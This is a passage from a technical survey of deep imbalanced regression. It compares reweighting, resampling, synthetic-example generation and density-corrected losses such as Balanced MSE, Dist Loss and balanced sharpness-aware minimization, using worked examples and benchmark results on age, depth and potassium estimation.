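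Label errors cannot explain the whole pattern, because it also appears on AgeDB-DIR. The photographs were collected by hand, and *AgeDB* describes the labels as accurate to the year and free of noise. The few-shot error on AgeDB-DIR is still twice the many-shot error, compared with 3.6 times on IMDB-WIKI-DIR. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from better labels, since the two datasets also differ in size and in which ages are rare.

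Rare targets may be harder to predict, or the error measure may make them seem so. In indoor scenes the rare depths are mostly the large ones, and an error of half a metre is relatively much smaller at nine metres than at one. On NYUD2-DIR, the root-mean-square error is 3.6 times as large in the few-shot region as in the many-shot region. When Yang and colleagues measured relative error by comparing the logarithms of the depths, the ratio was only about 1.6. Predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.16 at common depths and 1.28 at rare ones.

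Shrinkage toward common values is hard to tell apart from the effect of having few examples, because the two usually occur together. Kowatsch and colleagues separated them using a synthetic dataset whose targets clustered around 0 and 1, keeping the number of cases near 1 fixed while adding cases near 0. When the two clusters were equally large, a small network had an MAE of 0.09 on the cases near 1. With 20 times as many cases near 0, that error rose to 0.90, so the network was predicting about 0 for almost all the cases near 1. Its overall MAE still fell from 0.10 to 0.05, because the test data had the same imbalance as the training data.

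An ideal model trained with absolute error could behave similarly. If an input could belong to either cluster, the median target moves to 0 once most such cases have targets near 0. Stopping training too early could have the same effect. The experiment shows that the share of rare cases matters as well as their number, but not which of these two mechanisms was responsible.

Some newer benchmarks are much noisier. *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2026) uses AgeDB-DIR to test language models that can read images, and adds a dataset with 7,049 film posters for training, where the target is the film's average rating. A poster gives little information about a film's rating, so even ideal predictions would shrink strongly toward the average across films.

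The missing-ages test helps estimate how much of the few-shot error on IMDB-WIKI-DIR comes from having too few examples. In the full dataset, the plain model's error at ages with fewer than 20 photographs was 26.33 years. When Yang and colleagues made ages rare artificially, the error at ages with fewer than 20 photographs was between 10.85 and 15.35 years, and at ages with no photographs it was at most 22.67 years. The model therefore made larger errors at naturally rare ages than at ages it had never seen. Naturally rare ages lie at the ends of the range, where predictions can miss by more in one direction, and their labels are probably the least reliable. The comparison is rough because the training sets differ in size and the naturally rare ages supply only about 100 test photographs.

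## Resampling and reweighting the training data

The simplest remedy for a shortage of rare examples is to make each one count for more in the training loss. With a weight $w_i$ for each example, the loss becomes

$$\hat R_w(f)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Multiplying one house's loss by five has the same effect on the total training loss as entering the house in the records five times. Reweighting methods change how much each example's loss counts, while resampling methods change the dataset by copying rare examples, creating new ones or leaving out common ones.

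### The price of large weights

The town's records contain 900 small houses, 90 medium ones and 10 large ones. If each house has a weight of one over the number of houses in its size band, each band supplies a third of the total weight, and the fit depends heavily on ten noisy prices. The usual measure of the loss in precision is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

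which is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as precise as the weighted average. With weights of 1/900, 1/90 and 1/10, the sum of the weights is 3 and the sum of their squares is about 0.112, so 1,000 sales are worth about 80. Weights of one over the square root of the count are milder. They give the large houses 7 percent of the total weight, up from 1 percent, and leave an effective sample size of about 606.

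The agency's gain depends on the model. The table shows the errors of the earlier straight-line model against the conditional mean, in thousands of euros. Prices rise by 2 thousand euros per square metre up to 200 square metres and by 1 thousand after that, and the noise variance is 20,000.

| Weights | Effective sample size | Bias at 300 m² | Standard error at 300 m² | Total error at 300 m² | Total error at 100 m² |
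|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | +66 | 19 | 69 | 5 |
| One over the square root of the count | 606 | +36 | 25 | 44 | 5 |
| One over the count | 80 | +13 | 36 | 38 | 16 |

As the weight on the large houses grows, the line follows them more closely, so its bias at 300 square metres falls. Its standard error rises because the fit depends on fewer prices. Full inverse weights also triple the error for small houses, which make up nine tenths of the market. With only 200 sales in the same proportions, the lines in the first and last rows would both have an error of roughly 80 thousand at 300 square metres. With fewer sales, the unweighted line would be more accurate there.

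A flexible model gains less from weighting. Inverse weights don't change a ten-neighbour average at 300 square metres, because all ten houses are in the same band and have equal weights. Weighting helps a neighbour average only when its neighbourhood is too wide. With inverse weights, the 93-neighbour average at 300 square metres would be about 92 thousand too low instead of about 170 thousand.

### Weights based on the target

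Those weights depended on floor area. Methods for imbalanced regression usually weight by the target, so that rare prices count for more whatever the size of the house. This also changes the prediction that an ideal model would make. Hang, Wen and Lin (2025), in *Under-bagging nearest neighbors for long-tailed regression*, prove that under squared error with weights of $1/p(y)$, the best prediction is

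$$f^*(x)=\frac{\int y\,p(x,y)/p(y)\,dy}{\int p(x,y)/p(y)\,dy}$$

which is the conditional mean that would hold if every target were equally common. For the blurred photograph that could equally well show a 60-year-old or a 70-year-old, in a dataset with nine times as many 60-year-olds, the best prediction moves from 61 to 65. On photographs with the original mix of ages, the mean squared error rises from 9 to 25. On an even mix it falls from 41 to 25. A higher error on an ordinary test set is therefore the expected result of weighting by the target, and no sign that the method has failed.

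The simplest scheme divides each example's loss by the number of training examples in its target interval. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, where these counts range from 1 to 7,149, a photograph from the rarest age would get 7,149 times the weight of one from the most common age. Dividing by the square root of the count instead reduces that ratio to about 85.

Yang and colleagues instead divide by the smoothed label density, which also counts examples with neighbouring targets. They call this label distribution smoothing (LDS). In the earlier example, the smoothed count was 5 for age 3 and 301 for age 40, so LDS gives a photograph of a three-year-old about 60 times the weight of one of a 40-year-old. Raw inverse weights would be the same for both ages.

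DenseWeight, which Steininger, Kobs and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids dividing by the density:

$$w(y)\propto\max\big(1-\alpha\,p'(y),\ \epsilon\big)$$

Here $p'(y)$ is the estimated label density, rescaled so that the rarest target has 0 and the most common has 1, $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the town's three counts and $\alpha=0.5$, the weights are 0.5, 0.96 and 1, so a large house gets only twice the weight of a small one. With $\alpha=1$, the weights are about 0, 0.91 and 1. Rare examples can't get enormous weights, but a large $\alpha$ effectively discards the common ones.

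Weights can also be applied to the output layer alone. Yang and colleagues adapted this method from classification and call it regressor re-training. They train the whole network with the ordinary loss, then freeze every layer except the output layer and retrain that layer with inverse weights. The network therefore learns its features from all the data at its natural frequencies, and the weights affect only how the output layer turns those features into a prediction.

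### Leaving out common examples

Undersampling reaches a similar balance by deletion. Hang and colleagues first estimate the label density $\hat p(y)$ with a histogram, whose intervals become narrower as the dataset grows. They then keep each example with probability

$$a(x_i,y_i)=\frac{\min_j \hat p(y_j)}{\hat p(y_i)}$$

so an example with the rarest target always stays, and one whose target is ninety times as common stays with a probability of 1 in 90. If the town's bands were price bands, about 30 of the 1,000 sales would remain, ten from each band. That is well below the effective sample size of 80 under inverse weights, because deletion discards information that a small weight would keep.

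To recover some of it, Hang and colleagues draw many such subsets, fit a neighbour average to each and average the predictions (bagging). This had a lower balanced squared error than an ordinary neighbour average on all ten tabular datasets they tried, but a higher ordinary squared error on five of them. On the abalone data, balanced error fell from 0.310 to 0.202 and ordinary error rose from 0.008 to 0.020. They also prove that the balanced error falls at the best possible rate as the dataset grows, assuming that the joint density of inputs and targets never drops below a fixed positive number, which excludes very long tails.

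In *A Selective Under-Sampling (SUS) Method for Imbalanced Regression*, Aleksic and García-Remesal (2026) remove common examples that add little information, rather than choosing deletions at random. An iterative version returns discarded examples to the training set over time. When the model was a neural network, the method typically beat both random undersampling and SMOGN, described below, across 15 regression datasets, five synthetic datasets with many inputs, and two sets of photographs labeled by age.

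### Inventing rare examples

Oversampling by copying adds nothing that weights could not do. SMOTER, which Torgo, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *SMOTE for regression* (2013), creates new examples between existing ones. A relevance function first gives each target a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for more extreme values, and examples above a threshold, often 0.5, count as rare. Very high and very low targets form separate groups. For each rare example $(x_i,y_i)$, the algorithm finds its nearest neighbours in the same group, typically five, and picks one of them, $(x_j,y_j)$, at random. It then generates

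$$x=x_i+u\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad y=\frac{d_j\,y_i+d_i\,y_j}{d_i+d_j}$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the distances from the new input to the two originals. The nearer original therefore has more influence on the new target. Finally, the algorithm keeps only a random selection of the common examples.

Suppose a house of 300 square metres sold for 700 thousand euros and one of 340 sold for 780 thousand. A synthetic house a quarter of the way between them has 310 square metres and a price of 720 thousand, which is what such a house would cost in the town. Interpolation is harder for the house by the lake, which has 100 square metres and sold for 580 thousand, because its nearest neighbours among expensive houses are all much larger. Halfway between it and a 240-square-metre house with the same price is a synthetic house of 170 square metres for 580 thousand.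 That is about 140 thousand above the typical price for its size, and nothing in the records explains the difference.

SMOGN (Branco, Torgo and Ribeiro, 2017) reduces this risk. According to R Documentation's *SMOGN algorithm for imbalanced regression problems*, it interpolates between two examples only if they are close. Otherwise, it copies the first one and alters it slightly by adding Gaussian noise. From the lake house, it might generate a house of 101 square metres for 583 thousand. Such copies stay near real cases, but they still raise the predicted price of every house of about 100 square metres, just as a larger weight would. Branco and colleagues found that SMOGN helped random forests and MARS, a method that fits bent lines, more than the other models they tested.

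Later methods do not use a fixed threshold to separate rare examples from common ones. Alahyari and Domaratzki (2025), in *Local distribution-based adaptive oversampling for imbalanced regression*, use k-means to cluster examples by their inputs and target together. They create new examples in each cluster by picking real ones at random and adding Gaussian noise to their inputs and target, scaled to an estimate of the cluster's density. Smaller or sparser clusters usually grow by a larger factor, and all real examples are kept. In tests with a small neural network on 45 tabular datasets, this method had the lowest MAE on 29. SMOGN had the highest on 28 and was often worse than no correction.

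*SMOGAN* (2025) filters the oversampler's output with a second network, trained only on real rare cases, which rejects synthetic examples that do not resemble them. *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi, 2026) combines synthetic examples with a loss that weights each example according to the rarity of both its target and its learned features. On 16 datasets, this combination improved on the same regression models used alone.

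Any method of generating extra examples has only the town's ten large houses to work from. Their average price has a standard error of about 45 thousand euros, and a thousand generated houses placed between them would have the same error. The generated houses can still help because they add an assumption, such as that prices change smoothly between neighbouring sizes. Where the assumption holds, it reduces the error in somewhat the same way as a straight line does.

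### Results on photographs and text

The assumption behind interpolation does not hold for photographs. Yang and colleagues tested most of these methods with a ResNet-50 on AgeDB-DIR. The table gives the MAE in years.

| Method | Whole test set | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 7.77 | 6.62 | 9.55 | 13.67 |
| SMOTER | 8.16 | 7.39 | 8.65 | 12.28 |
| SMOGN | 8.26 | 7.64 | 9.01 | 12.09 |
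| Square-root weights | 7.81 | 7.16 | 8.80 | 11.20 |
| Square-root weights, smoothed density | 7.67 | 6.98 | 8.86 | 10.89 |
| Last layer retrained | 7.74 | 6.98 | 8.79 | 11.99 |
| Last layer retrained, smoothed density | 7.72 | 7.00 | 8.75 | 11.62 |

Every method lowered the error at rare ages and raised it at common ones. SMOTER and SMOGN raised the error at common ages most, by 0.8 and 1.0 years, and did worse than the plain model over the whole test set. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR they barely helped even at rare ages. SMOTER reduced the few-shot error from 26.33 to 25.28 years, and SMOGN reduced it to 25.93. Square-root weights reduced it to 22.76, or 22.51 with smoothed density, and barely changed the error at common ages. On sentence similarity, both oversamplers raised the few-shot squared error, from 0.984 for the plain model to 1.154 for SMOTER and 1.175 for SMOGN.

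SMOTER interpolates between neighbours, which Yang and colleagues found for photographs by comparing pixel values. Two photographs with similar pixel values may share a dark background or a tilt of the head and little else. Interpolation averages them pixel by pixel. Interpolating between houses of 300 and 340 square metres gives a plausible house of 320, but averaging photographs of a two-year-old and a four-year-old gives a double exposure that doesn't look like a three-year-old. Realistic faces occupy a thin, curved part of the space of all possible images, and a straight line between two of them leaves it almost at once. The oversamplers also discard common photographs, which probably accounts for some of the extra error at common ages. The benchmark does not separate this effect from that of the unrealistic images.

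Smoothed weights can help slightly at ages that have no photographs and so no weight of their own. In the test with two humps of training ages, they reduced the error at missing ages between the humps from 16.13 to 14.14 years, and at ages outside the training range from 18.19 to 17.38 years. On indoor depth, smoothed inverse weights lowered the root-mean-square error in the few-shot region from 2.123 to 1.954 metres but raised it in the many-shot region from 0.591 to 0.671 metres. This tradeoff is similar to the one in the town example.

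The gains from reweighting don't always replicate. On sentence similarity, Yang and colleagues reported that smoothed inverse weights cut the overall squared error from 0.974 to 0.914. In Alahyari's later experiments, the error was 0.932 without the weights and 0.939 with them.

### Generating features instead of images

Alahyari's own method, LatentDiff, avoids the double exposure by inventing examples after the photograph has passed through the network. A trained ResNet-50 turns each photograph into 2,048 features. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps, then learns to produce such features for a given target interval. How many new examples each target $y$ gets depends on a priority score,

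$$P(y)\propto\lambda\,\bar e_y+(1-\lambda)\left(1-\frac{n_y}{\max_{y'}n_{y'}}\right)$$

where $\bar e_y$ is the network's mean absolute error at that target, $n_y$ the number of real examples, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A filter discards generated features that lie unusually far from the real ones for the same target, and the output layer trains on the mixture.

On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, the few-shot MAE was 18.21 years for the plain model, 15.64 with smoothed weights, 14.03 with square-root weights and 9.83 with LatentDiff. LatentDiff also reduced the medium-shot error from 15.22 to 11.81 and the many-shot error from 7.44 to 7.24. Adding smoothed weights to LatentDiff lowered the few-shot error further, to 9.15. On sentence similarity, LatentDiff reduced the few-shot squared error from 1.039 to 0.948 but raised the medium-shot error from 0.938 to 1.127.

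An improvement of eight years at the rarest ages is surprisingly large for a method that leaves the feature extractor unchanged. The generator trains on all ages, so it can transfer what it learns about the features of ten-year-olds to those of five-year-olds, but it cannot restore a difference between two faces that the earlier layers have lost. The filter is also less reliable at the rarest ages, where it matters most. It uses the covariance matrix of the real features at each target, and a matrix for 2,048 features estimated from fewer than 20 photographs has no inverse, so these ages require some approximation. The few-shot test group is also small, so a replication would be useful.

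### When weights stop mattering

A polynomial that passes through every training point has zero error at each of them, so its weighted error is also zero, whatever the weights. Large neural networks can often fit every training example too, so weights may have no effect on them.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weighting on classification. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs this effect had disappeared for most of the ratios. Networks with different weights agreed on 82 percent of test images on average, slightly more than the 78 percent for networks that differed only in their random starting point.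 The effect can take a long time to fade. BERT, a language model usually adapted to a new task in three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before the most heavily weighted versions stabilized.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a formal theory for these findings. The result for regression comes from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, where ERM is ordinary unweighted training. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with more parameters than training examples. With weights $q_i$, learning rate $\eta$ and squared error, each step of gradient descent is

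$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,x_i\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

Whatever the weights, training changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs $x_i$. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one parameter setting reachable this way fits every example exactly. The weights affect the route and speed of training, but every weighted version that brings the training error to zero ends at that setting. This also holds for weights that change during training, provided each settles at a positive value.

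Zhai and colleagues extend the proof to very wide neural networks trained with squared error, where the gap between the weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. They also trained a 784-parameter linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, inverse weighting and a method that repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the larger error all produced the same parameters.

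Regularization can restore the effect of the weights. An L2 penalty grows as the parameters move away from their starting point, so the model no longer fits everything exactly and the weights determine which examples it fits worse. But the penalty has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the penalized model's training error still falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalized model by at most the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$. On the six digits, a penalty of 0.1 did not change where training ended, but a penalty of 10 did. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 penalties and batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, did not. They object that users must then adjust the size of a penalty to control something that the weights were supposed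 to control.

Early stopping works for a similar reason, since it ends training while the errors are still large enough for the weights to matter. It is not reliable either. Zhai and colleagues point to large comparisons on real tasks in which weighted methods did not clearly beat ordinary training even with early stopping, though most of that evidence concerns classification.

The age benchmarks show that weights can still matter for regression in practice. Yang and colleagues trained networks with batch normalization for 90 epochs, and square-root weights cut the few-shot error by two to four years. Those networks evidently had not reached the state the theorem describes, and much longer training might erase part of the gain.

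The same objection applies to copying rare examples. Deleting examples or generating new ones is different because it changes which points the model has to fit. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from one class changed a network's predictions, and that weights intended to compensate for the removal did not restore the balance. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding training examples, including generated ones, or starting from a model pretrained on a large dataset.

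Retraining only the last layer partly avoids the problem. On a ResNet-50, that layer has 2,049 parameters, and AgeDB-DIR has 12,208 training photographs, so the layer generally cannot fit them all and the loss weights still affect the result. But if the first stage of training has already fitted every photograph exactly, the weighted loss is zero before retraining begins and the last layer does not change.

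## Loss functions that correct for label density

Several newer methods change the loss function itself instead of weighting each example's ordinary loss. The best known is Balanced MSE, which builds the label density into the squared error.

### A Gaussian centred on the prediction

Minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the training targets under a Gaussian centred on the prediction $f$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for all cases. The Gaussian then models the distribution of training targets for a given input. By Bayes' rule, this distribution gives more weight to targets that are common in the training data, which shifts $f$ towards them.

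In *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues give the Gaussian a different job. It describes the targets that would go with the input if all target values were equally common. Training data does not look like that, so before comparing the Gaussian with a training target they multiply it by the label density $p(y)$ and rescale:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\frac{N(y;f,\sigma^2)\,p(y)}{\int N(y';f,\sigma^2)\,p(y')\,dy'}$$

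The loss is the negative logarithm of this expression. For a fixed $\sigma$, and without the terms that do not depend on $f$, it is

$$L=\frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\int N(y';f,\sigma^2)\,p(y')\,dy'$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error. The second is large when the prediction lies among common targets, so it pushes predictions away from dense regions. If the label density is flat, the second term is constant and the loss is equivalent to ordinary squared error. At prediction time the model outputs $f$.

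The derivative shows where the optimum moves. Let $\bar y(f)$ be the average target under the rescaled distribution above. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}=\frac{\bar y(f)-y}{\sigma^2}$$

so an ideal model chooses $f$ such that $\bar y(f)$ equals the average training target for that input. In other words, it finds the prediction that the training density would have pulled to the observed average, and outputs the value from before the pull. In the earlier example $Y=X+\varepsilon$, the average target for an input of 1.5 is 1.5, and Balanced MSE predicts 3. The right $\sigma^2$ there is 2, the variance the targets would have under a flat density, although the training targets scatter around their mean with a variance of only 1. With $\sigma^2=1$ the correction would be half as large and the prediction 2.25.

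### Computing the integral within a batch

The integral needs the label density. Ren and colleagues offer three ways to get it. The first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training targets, which gives the integral in closed form. The second adds up the smoothed density over target intervals. The third needs no density estimate, because it treats the targets in the current training batch $B$ as a random sample from the density:

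$$L=-\log\frac{e^{-(f-y)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{y'\in B}e^{-(f-y')^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This is the loss of a classifier that has to pick the right target out of those in the batch.

If the blurred photographs described earlier form a batch, with nine of 60-year-olds and one of a 70-year-old, squared error is lowest at a prediction of 61. With $\sigma=5$, the average batch-based loss is 2.38 at a prediction of 61, 2.30 at 65 and 2.60 at 70. Its minimum is at 65, which is equally far from both ages, so the makeup of the batch alone accounts for the nine-to-one ratio of the labels.

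Inverse-frequency weights also give 65 here, and an ideal model would make the same predictions with either method. They differ when data is limited, because a large weight on a rare example also magnifies its noise. Ren and colleagues tested this on 1,024 points scattered around a straight line, with bell-shaped label densities of varying width. On evenly spread test targets, at the strongest imbalance, least squares had a mean squared error of 5.52, weighting by the true inverse density had 1.40, and Balanced MSE had 0.09 with the mixture method and 0.14 with the batch method. The researchers generated the data with Gaussian noise of equal size everywhere, which suits Balanced MSE perfectly.

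Inverse-density weighting and Balanced MSE are easy to confuse. *Digital Typhoon Dataset V3* (2026) tests a loss "inspired by" Balanced MSE for estimating typhoon strength. That loss multiplies each squared error by an inverse density, which the paper notes is conceptually different from Balanced MSE.

In a network large enough to fit every training example, weighting the examples in the loss stops mattering, but Balanced MSE with a fixed $\sigma$ still has an effect, because the prediction that minimizes the loss for a rare example lies beyond its target. However, Ren and colleagues usually learn $\sigma$ along with the network, and training can shrink $\sigma$ to zero once the network has memorized its data, which removes the correction. On the age photographs, they avoided this by training the network with the ordinary loss first and then retraining only its last layer with Balanced MSE.

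### Gains at rare ages and costs at common ones

The table shows the balanced MAE, in years, that they report on IMDB-WIKI-DIR.

| Method | Whole test set | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 13.92 | 7.32 | 15.93 | 32.78 |
| Last layer retrained with smoothed weights | 13.09 | 7.30 | 14.05 | 30.26 |
| Balanced MSE, batch | 12.69 | 7.59 | 12.90 | 28.28 |
| Balanced MSE, mixture | 12.66 | 7.65 | 12.68 | 28.14 |

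The few-shot error fell by 4.6 years and the many-shot error rose by 0.3. This trade-off depends on $\sigma$. Fixing $\sigma$ at 6 years gave errors of 7.27 years for many-shot ages and 29.79 for few-shot ages, and fixing it at 8 gave 7.80 and 27.83. On indoor depth, the mixture version cut the few-shot root-mean-square error from 2.123 to 1.703 metres and raised the many-shot error from 0.591 to 0.692.

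On the age data, Ren and colleagues compared Balanced MSE only with the plain model and last-layer retraining. Square-root weights with smoothed density, which Yang and colleagues had already tested, did slightly better than Balanced MSE on the ordinary few-shot MAE (22.51 years against 23.05) and many-shot MAE (7.31 against 7.58). So Balanced MSE's advantage over weighting in the synthetic test did not clearly carry over to photographs.

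### What the loss assumes about use

Balanced MSE suits a model that will face all target values about equally often, or whose user cares about them equally. If the model will see the same mix of target values as in training, the correction raises the average error. In the example $Y=X+\varepsilon$, Balanced MSE leads to the forecast $2X$, which doubles the mean squared error on data with the training mix. A user who expects a different, known mix $p_{\text{use}}(y)$ can replace $p(y)$ in the integral with $p(y)/p_{\text{use}}(y)$. When the two mixes are the same, the correction disappears.

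The derivation also assumes label shift, meaning that $p(x\mid y)$ is the same in training and in use. For example, the 70-year-olds in new photographs must look like the 70-year-olds in the training photographs. Covariate shift violates this assumption.

Suppose that in the new setting $X$ has a variance of 4 instead of 1, while $Y$ is still $X+\varepsilon$. The best prediction is still $X$, with a mean squared error of 1, while the "balanced" forecast $2X$ has an error of 5, even though outcomes beyond 3 in either direction now make up 18 percent of cases instead of 3.4 percent. The correction fails because the inputs behind a given outcome have changed. Cases with $Y=3$ had an average $X$ of 1.5 in training and have 2.4 now. For the same reason, the estate agency would be wrong to correct its model upwards for the new branch among the villas, even though more of the sales there are expensive.

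Wrong labels, such as a child's age on a parent's face, can break the assumption too.

### Weighting by the current error

Focal-R, which Yang and colleagues adapted from a classification loss, does not use the label density at all. It gives more weight to examples the network currently gets wrong:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n S\big(|\beta e_i|\big)^{\gamma}\,e_i,\qquad S(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the absolute error and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings. Since $S$ is between 0.5 and 1 for any positive number, the largest errors get at most $2^\gamma$ times the weight of the smallest. With $\beta=0.2$ and $\gamma=1$, an error of 2 years gets a weight of 0.60 and an error of 20 years gets 0.98.

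With these settings, Focal-R is too mild to offset a strong imbalance. For the ten blurred photographs, it favours a prediction of 60, just as ordinary absolute error does. It also cannot distinguish large errors caused by a shortage of examples from those caused by noise or wrong labels.

As expected, few-shot MAE rose with Focal-R on IMDB-WIKI-DIR, from 26.33 to 26.96 years, and on the health scores, from 16.94 to 17.06 points. Many-shot MAE fell slightly on both, from 7.23 to 7.12 years and from 12.47 to 11.70 points. Focal-R slightly reduced few-shot error only on sentence similarity and AgeDB-DIR, where MAE fell from 13.67 to 13.00 years.

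### Matching the distribution of predictions

A model that shrinks its predictions toward the mean produces too few extreme ones. Nie, Tang and Hong (2024), in *Dist Loss*, penalize this directly. For a batch of $M$ cases, they estimate how many targets of each value the training density would produce and write those values out in order, as $s_1\le\dots\le s_M$. Then they sort the batch's predictions and compare the two lists position by position. Without the weights they also apply, the loss is

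$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M(\hat y_i-y_i)^2+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M(\hat y_{(j)}-s_j)^2$$

where $\hat y_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest prediction. In their illustration the expected list is 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 6 and the sorted predictions are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, so the lists differ by 1 on average. Sorting has no usable gradient, and they replace it with a smooth approximation.

The method matches the distribution of predictions to that of the training labels rather than to a flat distribution, so by itself it corrects less than Balanced MSE. In the example $Y=X+\varepsilon$, predictions with the same spread as the outcomes are $1.41X$. Among cases with $Y=3$, they average 2.1, compared with 1.5 for the ideal mean and 3 for the balanced prediction. Their overall squared error is 1.17. Nie and colleagues also weight both sums by inverse frequency in their experiments, which pushes predictions out further.

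In their main test, they trained a network to estimate blood potassium from the heart's electrical signal (the ECG), which carries some information about it. Potassium of 3.5 millimoles per litre or less, or of 5.5 or more, can cause fatal heart rhythms. The training set had 365,549 single-lead ECGs paired with potassium measurements, most of them normal, and the test set was balanced.

| Method | Whole test set | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
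|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 1.235 | 0.274 | 0.685 | 1.771 |
| Smoothed weights | 1.092 | 0.368 | 0.638 | 1.510 |
| Balanced MSE | 1.106 | 0.606 | 0.727 | 1.417 |
| Dist Loss | 1.044 | 0.606 | 0.674 | 1.329 |

The figures are MAE in millimoles per litre. Dist Loss cut the few-shot error by a quarter but more than doubled the many-shot error. If 90 percent of a hospital's patients fell in the many-shot region, 8 percent in the medium-shot and 2 percent in the few-shot, the average error would rise from 0.34 to 0.63. Nie and colleagues consider errors on normal patients unimportant, but an error of 0.6 can cause a false alarm for a patient whose true level is a healthy 4.0, and hospitals see many more healthy levels than abnormal ones. Even with Dist Loss, the few-shot error is 1.3, which is most of the width of the normal range.

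Nie and colleagues report that Dist Loss lowered the few-shot error on AgeDB-DIR from 12.89 to 9.12 years and raised the many-shot error from 6.56 to 7.57. The few-shot gain is in doubt because Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, reran the method and got 12.12 for few-shot ages and 9.65 for many-shot ages. When they reran Balanced MSE, they got a few-shot error of 9.69, close to the 9.61 that Nie and colleagues reported.

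### Flat minima for rare targets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression*, instead attribute poor predictions on rare labels to sharp minima. Small changes to their network's parameters steeply raised its loss on rare ages but barely changed its loss over all ages. Networks at sharp minima often do worse on new data.

Ordinary sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat minima. At each step it first moves the parameters $\theta$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters:

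$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

With uneven data, SAM's first step mostly tests flatness for common targets. If a model has one parameter for 990 common cases and another for 10 rare ones, with equally large gradients per case, SAM with $\rho=0.1$ shifts the rare cases' parameter by only 0.001. Liu and colleagues instead compute $\epsilon$ from a weighted loss, which in this example raises the shift to 0.010 with square-root weights and 0.071 with full inverse weights. The second step can keep the original loss, so the method can make the rare region flatter without moving the ideal prediction. In most of their tests, however, they used square-root weights in the second step too.

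On AgeDB-DIR, with a smaller network than in the original benchmark but stronger image augmentation, the MAE in years was as follows.

| Method | Whole test set | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 6.69 | 5.96 | 7.74 | 10.69 |
| Square-root weights | 6.39 | 5.96 | 7.16 | 8.39 |
| Square-root weights and SAM | 6.23 | 5.64 | 7.31 | 8.82 |
| Square-root weights and balanced SAM | 6.07 | 5.80 | 6.30 | 7.93 |

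Ordinary SAM reduced error at common ages and increased it at rare ones, as the argument predicts. Balanced SAM reduced error in every region, unlike Balanced MSE and Dist Loss. The weights account for 2.3 years of its 2.8-year reduction in few-shot error. With an unweighted loss in the second step, balanced SAM reduced few-shot error only to 9.92 years.

The results were less consistent on other datasets. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, the few-shot MAE was nearly the same with weights alone (21.30 years) as with balanced SAM (21.34), although the balanced few-shot MAE fell from 29.83 to 26.47. On indoor depth, the few-shot error fell from 1.912 to 1.705 metres, but the many-shot error rose from 0.604 to 0.728.

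### Noise that differs between cases

The size of Balanced MSE's correction depends on $\sigma$, which is the same for all cases. If targets become half as common with every ten years of age, a shared $\sigma$ of 5 raises every prediction by 1.7 years, the same amount as in the earlier example of noisy readings. The right correction would be 0.3 years for a sharp photograph with $\sigma=2$ and 4.4 years for a blurred one with $\sigma=8$.

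Noise often varies with the target. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) measured how much the targets of each training case's 20 nearest neighbours differ in several sensor datasets, on a scale where 0 means that they agree and 1 means that they differ as much as the whole dataset does. For airborne dust (PM10), this measure was about 0.1 at low values and above 3.5 in the upper tail. Sparsity probably causes part of that rise, because the neighbours of a rare case lie farther away.

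Zhou and colleagues show why a network that predicts its own $\sigma(x)$ alongside the mean $\mu(x)$, trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss $\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, can do worse on rare targets. The gradient for the mean is the error divided by $\sigma^2$, and training pushes $\sigma^2$ towards the squared error. When the two are equal, the gradient from an example with an error of 20 years is a tenth as large as the gradient from one with an error of 2 years, whereas under squared error it would be ten times as large. The network therefore learns to predict a high variance for rare cases instead of an accurate mean. In their tests on AgeDB-DIR, this loss had a few-shot error of 14.28 years, against 13.38 for the plain model.

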